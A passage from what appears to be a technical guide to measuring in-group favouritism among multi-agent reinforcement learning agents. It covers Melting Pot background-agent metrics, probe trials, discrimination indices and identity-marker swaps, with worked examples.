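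### Measuring what happens to the background agents

Secondary measures proposed in both versions of the benchmark would expose such losses. The simplest is the background per-capita return, which is the mean return of the background agents. In the orchard example, it falls from 14 to 8. Agapiou and colleagues suggest using it to study whether focal agents harm the wider population without harming themselves, and as a hint of how trained agents might affect people.

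They also propose measuring inequality among the background agents. Leibo and colleagues give a formula based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. For *b* background agents with returns rᵢ, counting negative returns as zero, equality is

Q = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ|) / (2*b* Σᵢ rᵢ).

If the two blue agents earn 8 each, Q is 1. If one earns 14 and the other 2, the average is still 8 but Q is 1 − 24/64 = 0.625. We would expect blue agents to lose equally if red agents treated them all badly, so an unequal loss is a reason to look for a cause particular to the poorer agent, such as a bad starting position or a habit of shooting first. When only one background agent earns anything, the formula given by Leibo and colleagues makes Q equal to 1/*b*, not 0 as they say. With two background agents, Q therefore can't fall below 0.5, and a Q of 0.55 means that one of them earned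 nearly everything.

Leibo and colleagues applied both measures to agents trained by three algorithms. They trained an ordinary version with each algorithm, where agents seek their own reward, and a "prosocial" version, where all agents in the training run share their rewards. On average, background agents earned more alongside the prosocial version. The main exceptions were the cooking and chemistry games, where the prosocial agents had learned too little to be useful partners. Equality among the background agents usually didn't fall.

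Weak agents leave more for everyone else, which may explain why generosity learned within a training group seemed to carry over to strangers. In a version of the orchard where a single agent can defend a room full of apples, ordinary agents trained with an algorithm called A3C earned 44.0 each when four of them visited twelve strangers, while their prosocial counterparts earned 1.5. The background agents may well have prospered next to the prosocial visitors, but the visitors' poor performance would explain this better than generosity.

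The analysis also left out every resident-mode scenario, because Leibo and colleagues wanted a large enough sample of background agents in each scenario it included. The resident-mode scenarios are the ones where focal agents are numerous enough to gang up on outsiders.

### Separating favouritism from greed

The fall from 14 to 8 shows that blue agents do worse among red agents than among comparable strangers, but not that red agents treat blue ones differently from their own kind. Red agents may pick fast and leave patches nearly bare, so that few apples regrow. Each red agent would then lower the returns of everyone around it, red or blue, while its own picking more than made up for what it lost to the others.

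To tell the two explanations apart, the experimenter needs to know how two *red* agents would do in the same two places. They must play among the five agents from run C as well as among five other red agents, because in the all-red group they might earn more than the blue pair just by being better pickers. The next table shows the pair's average return under each explanation.

| The five | The pair | If red agents are greedy with everyone | If red agents favour their own |
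|---|---|---|---|
| Run C | Run B | 14 | 14 |
| Run A | Run B | 8 | 8 |
| Run C | Run A | 24 | 14 |
| Run A | Run A | 18 | 18 |

Under either explanation, a red pair among red agents earns 18 and a blue pair earns 8, a 10-point difference that could easily be mistaken for favouritism. The explanations differ in the third row. If red agents are greedy, the red pair earns 24 among agents from run C and loses 6 points when the five background agents are red, the same loss as the blue pair. If red agents are ordinary pickers that favour their own, the red pair gains 4 points among red agents while the blue pair loses 6. Subtracting the blue pair's change from the red pair's gives 0 if red agents are greedy and 10 if they favour their own.

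As in a cross-play matrix, this comparison assumes that run C's agents treat A and B alike and that separate effects add up, which may not be true in an orchard. Seven greedy agents may strip patches that would have survived five greedy agents and two restrained ones. The red pair would then lose more than 6 points among red agents, and the comparison could miss real favouritism. Shared conventions can make it suggest favouritism where there is none, just as they can widen a cross-play gap. It therefore helps to count how often the five background agents fire at each pair per encounter, as well as what the pair earns.

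The estimate of 10 combines four averages, so it is noisier than any one of them. If the pair's average return has a standard deviation of 6 points between episodes, 80 episodes give a standard error of about 0.67 for each row and 1.34 for the final figure. More episodes reduce this error, but the experimenter must repeat the whole comparison with several versions of run A to learn whether another training run would produce the same behaviour.

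### Choosing the background agents

Melting Pot's designers chose background agents that would pose a challenge, so many of them behave unusually. The simplest do nothing. In the territory games, players claim walls by painting them and earn reward from the walls they hold, and a hit from a player's beam can remove another player for the rest of the episode. Agapiou and colleagues place a motionless agent among eight focal ones in some of these games, and point out that it is easy to eliminate, which leaves the land to be split eight ways instead of nine. Focal agents that eliminate it may be taking advantage of an easy target rather than favouring their own group, and they might do the same to a training partner that stood still. An experimenter can check by freezing one of the training partners in place.

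Other background agents learn their behaviour from extra rewards given only during training. Agapiou and colleagues produced pacifists by penalising every use of the beam. To produce aggressive agents that still sought apples, they trained agents on the normal reward alongside other agents that earned a bonus for zapping. When a behaviour was too complicated for one reward, they trained an agent to pursue several goals on command and wrote a short script to switch between them. One such agent cleans a polluted river only while other players are cleaning it. Leibo and colleagues then watched each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and rejected those that didn't behave as intended.

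Pacifists are especially useful for studying favouritism because they never shoot, so focal agents that fire at them can't be retaliating. But a pacifist is easier to rob than a normal agent, so the fair comparison is with a pacifist from the focal agents' own run. That run therefore has to include one during training.

Scripted agents are easy to control and reproduce, but their movements may look unlike anything the focal agents saw in training, and that strangeness could cause a hostile reaction. For most purposes, the best background agents come from a separate run with the same algorithm and reward, and they should match the focal agents in skill. Agapiou and colleagues show an easy way to vary skill in their cooking games, where the "semi-skilled" chefs are the skilled chefs from earlier in training. An experimenter could save blue agents at several stages and choose the stage at which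 they earn as much as red agents when both play among agents from run C. The two groups should also overharvest and fire at similar rates in that setting, since agents with equal returns can still differ in how much they provoke others.

### What each mode reveals

Resident mode gives the focal agents the most opportunity to act together against outsiders. In the seven-player orchard, two of the five focal agents can chase a blue agent while the other three keep picking. Resident mode also provides the least information about the victims, because each episode yields only two background returns, so these trials need more episodes.

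In visitor mode, the focal agents are instead the minority. This mode usually tests whether newcomers can pick up local customs. For example, in a berry-growing game for sixteen players, four focal agents that prefer red berries join twelve background agents that plant green ones. All berries ripen faster when most are the same colour, so the visitors do best by planting green too.

A lone visitor has no group member to favour, which makes it a useful control. If a single red agent fires at blue agents as often per encounter as each of five red agents does, its hostility doesn't depend on having allies nearby. If it fires less, red agents may join in when others of their group attack, or a lone agent may just be more cautious when outnumbered. Gradually changing the number of red agents can help distinguish these explanations. With two visitors, the experimenter can also see whether each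 spares the other while competing with the same strangers. *Melting Pot 2.0* already places two focal agents among five background agents in some of its orchard scenarios.

### Copies of the same agent

Melting Pot fills the focal places by sampling with replacement, so the same policy can take several places in one episode. If a run produced seven agents and the test has five focal places, the chance that all five are different is (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3) / 7⁵, or about 15%. The other 85% or so of episodes contain at least two copies of the same agent. The agents never met their own copies in training, because Agapiou and colleagues sampled without replacement during that phase.

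Agents may treat a copy of themselves differently from a training partner. The strategies that Knight and colleagues evolved could recognise copies of themselves by their opening moves. If trained agents did something similar in the orchard, they would appear to favour their training group when they favoured only copies of themselves.

Copies of the same agent can also perform badly together. In a chemistry game, agents trained with OPRE, an algorithm designed for games with several players, earned 237.9 each with their training partners. When copies of one agent filled every place, they earned 1.5. Leibo and colleagues explain that the agents had specialised and relied on others to do the rest of the work. Independent sampling penalises populations with a fixed division of labour by design, which is reasonable for measuring robustness. To test for favouritism, it is better to fill the places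 with five different policies and study copies in separate trials.

### Results from the commons and territory games

The table shows raw focal returns from the 2021 results for the orchard and territory games. The agents were trained with V-MPO, which had the best average score in that study. The shared-reward column shows the prosocial version of V-MPO.

| Game and company | V-MPO, own reward | V-MPO, shared reward | Random actions |
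|---|---|---|---|
| Open orchard, training partners only | 16.3 | 65.7 | 30.0 |
| Open orchard, 14 focal and 2 background | 16.2 | 24.5 | 10.1 |
| Open orchard, 10 focal and 6 background | 15.9 | 13.4 | 2.3 |
| Orchard with defensible rooms, training partners only | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.3 |
| Orchard with defensible rooms, 14 focal and 2 background | 96.8 | 26.0 | 0.2 |
| Orchard with defensible rooms, 4 focal and 12 background | 81.2 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
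| Open territory, training partners only | 62.6 | 23.0 | 4.8 |
| Open territory, 8 focal and 1 background | 40.5 | 17.1 | 4.7 |
| Open territory, 1 focal and 8 background | 94.2 | 39.0 | 7.5 |
| Territory with rooms, training partners only | 54.4 | 233.3 | 10.4 |
| Territory with rooms, 8 focal and 1 background | 128.0 | 161.5 | 9.1 |
| Territory with rooms, 1 focal and 8 background | 5.7 | 4.3 | 1.8 |

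In the open orchard, the self-interested agents earned about 16 whoever they were placed with. Agents acting at random earned almost twice as much among themselves, presumably because they were too inefficient to strip the patches. The shared-reward agents did far better with their training partners, but their return fell by more than 60% when aggressive overharvesters took two of the sixteen places. The focal return alone doesn't show whether the overharvesters gained by taking the apples that the others had spared or whether the orchard collapsed for everyone. Either way, agents that learned to drive the overharvesters out would probably score higher.

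Where one agent could defend a room, two newcomers made almost no difference to the self-interested agents' scores. An agent that shoots anyone who approaches its room should do about equally well whether or not the intruders are familiar, so the similar scores are consistent with the impartial exclusion that Perolat and colleagues observed. They are also consistent with an agent shooting strangers slightly more often than familiar agents, as long as it lost few apples by doing so.

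Agents can do better among strangers than among their training partners. A lone V-MPO agent earned 94.2 in the open territory game, compared with 62.6 among its training partners. The background agents kept painting over one another's walls and seldom used the beam, which may have given a more disciplined player an advantage. In the version with rooms, where the background agents were aggressive, a lone visitor earned almost nothing. An agent trained specifically for that scenario earned 273.4, so the visitor's low score reflects a lack of preparation more than an impossible task.

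Agapiou and colleagues rebuilt many of the scenarios, trained new agents and got a different ranking. The simplest algorithm, a modified A3C, now came first, and V-MPO second. They suspect A3C improved because it now had a component for rescaling rewards, which it had lacked in 2021. Prosocial training again gave worse results overall but the best results in the open orchard and the orchard with two entrances. Several scenarios remained very hard. When the residents of an orchard with defensible rooms faced visitors that zapped and harvested sustainably, even the exploiter did no better than random. In the territory game with rooms, some trained agents did worse than random when they visited eight motionless players. This fits Ni and colleagues' point that deep networks can be unpredictable in unfamiliar situations.

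A later contest, entered by 23 teams, also ranked agents by focal return, using 51 held-out scenarios. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the results with a statistical model that estimates each entry's cooperative abilities from its scores and the demands of each scenario. The top entries were more likely to score well where a scenario demanded no cooperative ability, and some lower-ranked entries turned out to be better at particular kinds of cooperation. The winner used a hand-written policy tailored to specific games. Tešić and colleagues suspect that at least one leading team had concentrated on scenarios in which cooperation brought little advantage. Such a ranking is therefore a poor way to choose agents that treat outsiders well.

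## Letting an agent choose between partners

Even careful counts of shots in a live orchard depend partly on what the other agents do. A probe trial removes most of their influence. It is a short controlled test in which a frozen agent makes one measurable choice, usually between two partners that differ only in their identity marker.

### How to run a probe trial

The experimenter copies an agent during training, freezes the copy, and puts it in a small arena with one red and one blue partner. The partners can't move or act. Their positions change at random between trials, so that a habit of turning left doesn't look like a preference for red. The trial ends when the agent interacts with a partner or runs out of time. An agent that ignores colour will choose red in about half of the trials where it makes a choice, so the distance of that fraction from 0.5 measures the bias.

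An experimenter can also test which partner an agent chooses to harm, by placing two motionless agents in the orchard, one red and one blue, each beside an equally full patch, and recording which one the tested agent zaps first. In an invented example, red agents zap the blue target first in 35 of 50 trials (0.70), and blue agents do so in 27 of 50 (0.54). The average share for the blue target is 0.62, perhaps because blue is easier to see against the background. Blue agents zap the red target first in the remaining 0.46 of their trials, so the average share for the outsider is (0.70 + 0.46) / 2 = 0.58. Of the red agents' excess of 0.20 over chance, 0.12 comes from the shared tendency to zap blue and 0.08 from favouring their own colour. Testing only the red agents would therefore overestimate their favouritism.

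Another useful check is to run some trials with two partners of the same colour, which should produce an even split between the two positions. Reporting how many trials end without a choice also helps, because agents that have only met moving partners may not know what to do with motionless ones. If most trials run out of time, the few remaining choices may be a poor guide to how the agent behaves in the game.

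A colour probe can't detect whether agents recognise one another by behaviour, because the partners in it don't move. To test for that, an experimenter could give both partners the same colour and have one replay the movements of an agent from run A and the other replay those of an agent from run B.

### Learning to prefer one's own colour

Köster and colleagues used probe trials to measure their agents' preference for partners of their own colour. They trained eight red and eight blue agents, each with its own neural network. The game has eight players, who collect red, green and blue resources and can then fire an "interaction beam" at another player who has collected something. The reward is proportional to how well the two collections match, which the game calculates by multiplying the two players' amounts of each resource and adding the results. The sum is 3 × 3 = 9 if both carry three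 green items, and zero if one carries three green items and the other three blue. The players' own colours don't enter the calculation. After the interaction, both players freeze for 16 steps and leave the game for 50.

Agents trained on two servers running the same game. The in-group server filled all eight places with agents of one colour. The mixed server drew from both groups in a ratio that varied between experiments, from 8:0, where the groups never met, to 4:4. The groups took turns as the majority. In the default 6:2 setting, agents spent on average half their episodes on each server. If the same holds for the other ratios, the share of an agent's co-players that came from the other group is as follows.

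| Ratio on the mixed server | Outsiders among co-players, mixed server only | Outsiders among co-players, both servers |
|---|---|---|
| 8:0 | 0% | 0% |
| 7:1 | 25% | 13% |
| 6:2 | 43% | 21% |
| 5:3 | 54% | 27% |
| 4:4 | 57% | 29% |

So even in the 4:4 setting, agents had far more experience with their own colour. Moving from 7:1 to 6:2 also adds much more contact than moving from 5:3 to 4:4.

Köster and colleagues ran probes every 5 million training steps, with a limit of 1,000 steps per trial. They averaged the choices in blocks of 30 million steps, which gave about 50 trials per block, few enough for chance to affect the result. Both red and blue agents preferred partners of their own colour. This bias was largest when the groups never met, and smaller the more outsiders the mixed server had. It appeared early and, in every setting with some contact, faded slowly as training went on. A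 single probe late in training could therefore miss a bias that had shaped how agents treated one another for much of the run. Probing saved copies from several stages avoids this.

The evidence for the effect of contact is a little weaker than the published statistics suggest. The main analysis compares twelve agents for each ratio, six of each colour, and treats them as independent. But the twelve learned by playing with one another in one training run, so a chance event could have affected them all. Köster and colleagues did repeat the 6:2 setting four more times and ran all five ratios again with other agent colours.

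Those other colours made the groups look more alike in two steps, going from plain red and blue to two similar shades of purple. The bias shrank as the colours became more similar. Varying the marker like this is a useful check on any probe, because a preference that depends on the marker should weaken when the marker becomes harder to see.

Two more variants changed the map. In the first, a wall kept the groups apart, though agents could see past it. Their bias was very high, so seeing outsiders didn't reduce it. In the second, the map had eight separate cells, seven of which had starting points for one red and one blue agent, so most agents could interact with an outsider or not at all. The bias disappeared, except in the 8:0 setting, where the two colours never shared a server. The agents' learning method and rewards were the same on all the maps, so a tester who finds no bias on one map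 can't assume that agents trained on another will be free of it.

### Ruling out separate conventions

Agents in this game could have a good reason to prefer their own colour. Red agents might learn to collect green resources while blue agents learn to collect red ones. If each agent carries six items, two red agents earn 36 together (in units of the matching sum), but a red and a blue agent earn nothing. Red agents would then be right to avoid blue ones, because their conventions clash. The risk of such a clash is greatest in settings where the groups never interact, since nothing there would align their conventions.

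To rule out this explanation, Köster and colleagues reran the experiment at every mixing ratio with only one kind of resource in each episode, so everyone has to collect the same thing and partners can't mismatch. Six items each makes 36 whichever group the partner belongs to. They reason that any bias that persists must come from familiarity rather than better coordination within the group. Their account of how the bias arises depends heavily on this control, because varying the amount of contact changes both familiarity and the opportunity to develop shared conventions.

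Agents can still differ in *how much* they collect before interacting, but this can't make each group prefer its own colour. If blue agents usually carry more, a blue partner is worth more to both red and blue agents.

The single-resource control is easy to adapt to other games. The experimenter removes the choice over which groups could have developed different conventions, retrains the agents, and repeats the probes. In the orchard, for example, an experimenter who suspected that groups had learned conflicting ways of circling the patches could make the patches too small to circle.

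### Telling outsiders apart

Another experiment tested whether a bad experience with one outsider could turn agents against the whole group. Köster and colleagues gave each agent a single distinctive pixel and made one agent in each group a worse partner. Interacting with that agent froze both agents for longer than the usual 16 steps, and the length of the freeze varied between runs. The mixed server always used the 7:1 ratio, so agents met few outsiders.

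The agents then faced two kinds of probe. The usual one offered a red and a blue partner without distinctive pixels. The other offered the slow partner beside a generic partner of the same colour, to test whether the agent had learned to avoid that individual. Agents didn't learn to avoid the slow partner in either group when the freeze was short, but learned to avoid it in both when the freeze was very long. At intermediate lengths, they avoided the slow member of their own group more reliably than the slow outsider, whom they had met less often. When the pixel was darker, the freeze had to be longer before agents learned to avoid either slow partner.

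Runs in which agents were much better at singling out the slow insider than the slow outsider tended to have a stronger colour bias. The correlation was 0.63 with the bright pixel and 0.58 with the dark one, from 13 runs each. Köster and colleagues interpret this as undue generalisation, in which agents that can't tell which outsider is slow become wary of all outsiders. This resembles the pooled blame in Montrey and Shultz's model, except that here the agents learned it.

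But the correlations are imprecise because there were so few runs. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.12 to 0.88 and from 0.04 to 0.86. The cause is also uncertain, because a run in which agents happened to interact less with outsiders would show both a stronger bias and poorer recognition, even if neither caused the other. In the main experiment, agents developed a colour bias even though no partner was worse than any other, so familiarity produces a bias without blame, and blame can at most add to it.

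### Why counts from a live game mislead

Besides using probes, Köster and colleagues counted who interacted with whom during normal play. In five runs of the 6:2 setting, agents interacted with their own colour more than random pairing would predict, whether they were in the majority or the minority.

They also showed why such counts don't measure an individual agent's bias. They placed four agents that had trained only on an evenly mixed server in a game with four agents from the default 6:2 setting. Each group had two red and two blue agents. The agents from the evenly mixed server interacted more with their own colour because their partners' preferences limited whom they could interact with.

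In an invented example, an impartial red agent starts ten interactions, five with red partners and five with blue. Biased agents start another ten with it, eight from red agents and two from blue. In the log, 13 of its 20 interactions (65%) are with red agents, even though it chose its own partners evenly. Counting only the interactions it started would help but might not be enough. Biased red agents tend to stay close to other red agents, so the nearest partner is more likely to be red when the impartial agent is ready to interact.

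The comparison with random pairing also depends on how the log counts meetings. Six agents of one colour and two of the other form 15 + 1 pairs within the groups and 12 between them, so random pairing would make 12 of 28 meetings (43%) mixed. Köster and colleagues instead use 12/44 (27%), which is right if the log records each meeting within a group twice, once for each player, and each mixed meeting once. If the log records every meeting once, that baseline is too low, and the comparison would understate the in-group preference.

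Probes avoid these problems because the partners can't influence the agent's choice. For the same reason, probes can't be used to predict how many interactions with outsiders an agent will have in a real game. Swapping the markers during full play, with every agent free to move, restores the other agents' responses while preserving the comparison.

### Choosing a rowing partner

In an earlier experiment, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues let agents choose partners in a game where colour could be informative. Six players have to cross a river to reach apples, and each boat needs two rowers. In each race, they have 65 steps to walk about and pick a partner, then 230 steps to row. A player can paddle or flail. If both paddle, the boat moves one cell every three steps. Flailing has only a 10% chance per step of moving the boat, whatever the partner does, and takes half a point from a partner who is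 paddling. Players can see one another's colour (purple or teal) and badge from the start, but learn how someone rows only by rowing with them or watching them.

The agent under study trained with frozen programs, or bots, drawn from a community of 20. Half of the bots were cooperators, which always paddled, and half were defectors, which always flailed. Half were purple and half were teal. Communities differed only in how colour was linked to behaviour. Each had *n* purple cooperators, *n* teal defectors, 10 − *n* purple defectors and 10 − *n* teal cooperators, with *n* from 0 to 10. At *n* = 10, every purple bot cooperated and every teal bot defected. At *n* = 0 the reverse was true, and at *n* = 5 colour did not predict behaviour.

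Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained one purple and one teal learner in each of the eleven communities on episodes of two races, and another pair on episodes of eight. They repeated this with two algorithms, A3C and V-MPO, each with and without an LSTM, a network memory that carries information from one step to the next, for a total of 176 learners.

After training, each learner played 50 test episodes with new bots whose colour was uncorrelated with their behaviour. Any learner that still chose partners by colour had therefore learned the habit in its training community.

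### The discrimination index

To measure this, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues counted how often each learner shared a boat with each type of bot. The following counts are invented.

| | Cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| Purple | 20 | 18 |
| Teal | 6 | 6 |

The discrimination index adds up the differences between the colours and subtracts the differences between the behaviours. With PC for purple cooperators, TD for teal defectors and so on, it is

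D = |PC − TC| + |PD − TD| − |PC − PD| − |TC − TD|.

Here the score is |20 − 6| + |18 − 6| − |20 − 18| − |6 − 6| = 14 + 12 − 2 − 0 = 24. The learner chose purple in 38 of 50 races but a cooperator in only 26, so it was choosing by colour. In simulated tests, an agent that chose at random scored between −10 and 10 in 95% of cases. One that took a particular colour whenever it could scored between 28 and 48, and one that took cooperators whenever it could scored between −48 and −28. The learner's score is well above the range for random choice but a little below the range for choosing purely by colour.

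The index has two drawbacks for anyone studying favouritism. It can be zero even when colour affects the learner's choices. Suppose the counts are 24 purple cooperators, 12 purple defectors, 12 teal cooperators and 2 teal defectors. The index is 12 + 10 − 12 − 10 = 0, although the learner chose purple 36 times out of 50. The learner also chose cooperators 36 times, so the two preferences cancel. The index also ignores which colour the learner preferred. Exchanging the purple and teal rows in the table above would still give 24, so a reader can't tell from the index alone whether a purple agent favoured purple. Researchers should publish the four counts along with the index.

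### Memory, experience and bias

The learners' index rose roughly in line with how strongly colour had predicted behaviour in their training community. This surprised Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, who had expected something closer to a threshold, since in theory an agent should always choose the better colour when it is available, even if the difference is small. They suggest that the learners were hedging, because the five bots in any one episode might not reflect the whole community.

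The next table gives the average index.

| Memory (LSTM) | Races per episode | First race | Last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| No | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Yes | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| Yes | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Learners that trained with eight races per episode discriminated less than those with two, and only the learners with memory discriminated less in the last race than in the first. Some of these averages fall within the range for random choice, but they include agents from communities where colour meant little, so they don't show that every learner was impartial. Even learners with the most favourable combination, V-MPO with memory and eight races, didn't reliably ignore colour.

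The learners had a lot to gain from judging partners by more than their group marker. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues compared four strategies in a simplified model. In their numerical example, a cooperator earns 3 with another cooperator and nothing with a defector, and half of all new partners cooperate.

| Strategy | Two races | Eight races |
|---|---|---|
| Choose by colour and never react | 3 | 12 |
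| Choose by colour, but leave a partner that defects | 3.75 | 21.0 |
| Choose by colour once, then use what every player did | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Know everyone's behaviour from the start | 6 | 24 |

The second strategy's payoff depends on how many races the agent wastes. If *q* is the chance that a new partner defects, the agent wastes the first race with probability *q*, the first two with probability *q*², and so on. Over *k* races, it expects to waste *q* + *q*² + … + *q*ᵏ and earns 3 in each of the rest. With *q* = ½, it wastes an average of 0.75 races out of two and just under one out of eight. Leaving bad partners is enough to nearly double the payoff over eight races compared with never reacting. The trained agents nevertheless behaved most like the first strategy. Those with memory could have used the second or third, because they could see the badges and the rowing.

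Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues attribute the learners' choices to statistical discrimination, and the design supports this. An agent loyal to its own colour would have a high index even after training in a community where colour and behaviour were unrelated, but the learners from those communities had a slightly negative index in the last race. Loyalty to training partners isn't a plausible explanation either, because all the bots in the test were strangers.

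The boat race shares a weakness with other live counts. Bots could move freely, so a learner might end up with a purple partner because a purple bot had followed it into a boat. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that a pairing may reflect either player's choice, but argue that competition for partners is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since the bias varied with the learner's training community. That argument supports comparisons between learners, but a single learner's score may still partly reflect the bots' choices.

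*Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents* (Duenez-Guzman, Comanescu and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up by largely the same team on reducing this discrimination by changing what the agents perceive.

### What the two designs can tell apart

An agent that prefers partners of its own colour may favour that colour for its own sake, may be used to it, or may have learned that partners of that colour tend to be better. These explanations predict different choices depending on the agent's training. The table gives the predictions for a red agent.

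| Training of the red agent | Attachment to own colour | Familiarity | Learned quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly red partners, equal quality | Red | Red | No preference |
| Mostly blue partners, equal quality | Red | Blue | No preference |
| Both colours equally, blue partners better | Red | No preference | Blue |

Köster and colleagues' experiment matches the first row, and the more biased communities in the boat race match the third or its mirror image. The two experiments suggest that trained agents can acquire a colour preference from familiarity and from learned quality. Neither tests the case in the second row. In Köster and colleagues' study, red agents always grew up mainly among red agents, so their own colour was also the familiar one. Raising a single red agent in the blue group would separate the two.

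*Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2024) describes an experiment in which zebrafish preferred fish with the pigment they had grown up around, whatever their own pigment was. McGraw and colleagues then trained simulated fish with no reward for company, only an internal curiosity reward for seeking out experiences they couldn't yet predict. Four orange fish grew up together in one tank and four blue fish in another. The researchers then froze the networks and placed each fish between an orange and a blue shoal. Most of the eight spent almost all of their time near the familiar colour, compared with about 62% for the zebrafish. When all eight shared a tank, they separated by colour.

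Fish raised alone showed little or no preference. This is some evidence against a built-in attachment to their own colour, though these fish may never have learned to approach other fish. As in Köster and colleagues' study, the simulated fish never grew up among the other colour. The result still shows that a preference for familiar partners can arise with a different reward, and when it is measured by time spent nearby instead of a single choice.

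Familiarity and learned quality are also harder to separate than the table implies. An agent that has mostly interacted with red partners may learn that they are rewarding before it learns the same about blue ones. Until then, it favours red partners because it has too little experience with blue ones to know that they are as good. More contact should correct this bias, as it did in Köster and colleagues' mixed settings. More training in a biased boat-race community wouldn't, because colour predicts who will paddle there. If an agent shows a colour bias, the experimenter can therefore continue its training with equal numbers of red and blue partners of equal quality, and see how quickly the bias fades.

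This works only if the partners stay equal in quality, and discrimination can make them unequal. In *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations*, Gelpí, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated workers who were good at gathering either wood or stone and sold their goods to a learning buyer. A sale went through only if the buyer correctly guessed which good the worker was offering. Each worker had a unique sixteen-digit code that the buyer could see. When the codes were unrelated to skill, the buyer learned about each worker individually, and its guesses matched the workers' skills 95% of the time. When three of the digits marked a group in which one skill was twice as common as the other, the buyer learned the group pattern first and applied it to everyone. Workers with the less common skill then began to offer what the buyer expected, even though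 they were bad at gathering it.

Gelpí and colleagues then replaced the workers, a fifth at a time, with new ones whose skills were unrelated to their group. The stereotype grew stronger. After the last replacement they brought in an untrained buyer, which learned the same stereotype from the workers' behaviour. By then, group membership did predict behaviour, but as a result of earlier discrimination. An experimenter who examined only the final population might miss this and conclude that the buyer was just responding to a real difference. Testing with held-out partners whose behaviour doesn't adapt, as in the boat race, avoids this circularity.

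In *Emergent in-group bias* (Miletitch and Raviv, 2026), as in the swarm model of self-domestication, robots that remembered their partners developed an in-group bias without any identity tags. A choice between two colours would not detect this bias. The probe would have to offer a familiar robot and a stranger that look alike except for whatever the robots use to tell individuals apart.

Individual choices also reveal only so much about a population. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) simulated societies of 100 agents that each had one of two arbitrary labels, exchanged opinions and learned whom to trust. The researchers biased some agents to perceive more agreement than there was in messages from agents with their own label, and less in messages from agents with the other. Depending on how strong the bias was and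 how many agents had it, the society could split into hostile camps that either followed the labels or had nothing to do with them. With a very strong bias, trust followed the labels regardless of opinion. Caticha and colleagues conclude that testing agents in isolation may detect a bias but can't show which of these states will result. Testing every agent would measure how strong and how common the bias is, but the experimenter would still have to let the agents interact to see its effect on the group.

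## Swapping and removing identity markers

In a marker swap, an agent sees the same co-player in another group's colour, and everything else stays the same. This test follows the definition of in-group favouritism more closely than any of the others. It can also be run in a full game, where the co-player moves, picks apples and shoots back, unlike the motionless partners in a probe trial.

### Comparing actions at a single moment

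The quickest version of the swap test needs no new episodes. The experimenter records ordinary play, picks a moment when a red agent has a blue one in view, and makes a copy of the red agent's observation in which the blue agent is red. The red agent's frozen network then receives both observations and gives a probability for each action.

| Action | Co-player looks red | Co-player looks blue |
|---|---|---|
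| Move towards the apples | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Turn | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Fire | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Wait | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Seeing blue instead of red raises the chance of firing by 25 percentage points. To include actions other than firing, the experimenter can halve the sum of the absolute changes in all the action probabilities: (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.25 + 0) / 2 = 0.25. This is the total probability that moved from some actions to others.

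One moment may be unusual, so it's better to repeat the swap at thousands of moments and report both the average change and how often it goes in the same direction. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) scored a similar swap this way in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. Their agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft that rewards each achievement only the first time. They paired real observations from early and late in the game and swapped the inventories, which gave all four combinations of setting and inventory. The late inventory, which suggests that the agent has already earned most of the available reward, lowered the network's prediction of future reward in both settings in 89.1% of pairs.

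Both inventories came from real play, so they were familiar to the agent, though some of the combinations may not have been. But the researchers measured predicted reward, not actions. An agent might expect less reward near a blue co-player without acting against it, so a test for favouritism should measure action probabilities.

The effect of a marker may also depend on the situation. Naderi and colleagues found that water in view usually raised the predicted reward most when the agent was short of both health and water. Similarly, red agents may spare blue ones while apples are plentiful and attack them when apples run low. The experimenter can check this by grouping moments by the number of apples nearby. Moments when the co-player is out of range should be analysed separately, because they would dilute any effect on firing.

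Identity markers are harder to swap when agents have memory. Köster and colleagues' agents had an LSTM, so what they had already seen could affect their next action. If such an agent has watched a blue co-player for 200 steps, repainting the co-player at step 201 causes a sudden colour change that never happens in the game. The experimenter can instead repaint the co-player throughout the recorded history and run that history through the network from the first step, but it still includes the agent's responses to blue, such as firing. Starting the swap before the two agents have met is safer.

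### Replaying a whole episode

Small changes in firing probability can build up over an episode or cancel out, so looking at single moments may not show their overall effect. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) describes a method that searches for a small change to the game's picture that would make the agent choose a different action. This could help find a marker the experimenter doesn't know about, but the method doesn't consider the long-term effects of following a policy.

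To measure those effects, the experimenter runs the game to the end twice from the same starting state and random seed, once with the co-player's real marker and once with the swapped one. The experimenter then compares how often the agent knocked the co-player out with the beam, and any helpful acts, such as leaving apples in a patch the co-player was approaching.

Reusing the seed often fails to give both runs the same random events. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) explains that a seed fixes the sequence of random numbers but not what the program uses each number for. Suppose the red agent spares the co-player because the co-player now looks red, and the co-player picks one more apple. If the program draws a random number for every apple waiting to regrow, it now needs an extra one. Every later event then receives a different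 number than it did in the original run, including events on the far side of the orchard.

Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, propose calculating each random number from the seed and a name for the event, such as "regrowth at square 12 on step 340". The same event then gets the same random number in both runs, whatever happened before it. Each agent's choice of action would also need its own name. Some events will have no counterpart in the other run, such as the regrowth of an apple that nobody picked there.

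Good matching reduces the number of episodes needed. If *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ are the numbers of knock-outs with and without the swap, the variance of the average difference over *M* pairs of episodes is

[Var(*Y*₁) + Var(*Y*₀) − 2 Cov(*Y*₁, *Y*₀)] / *M*.

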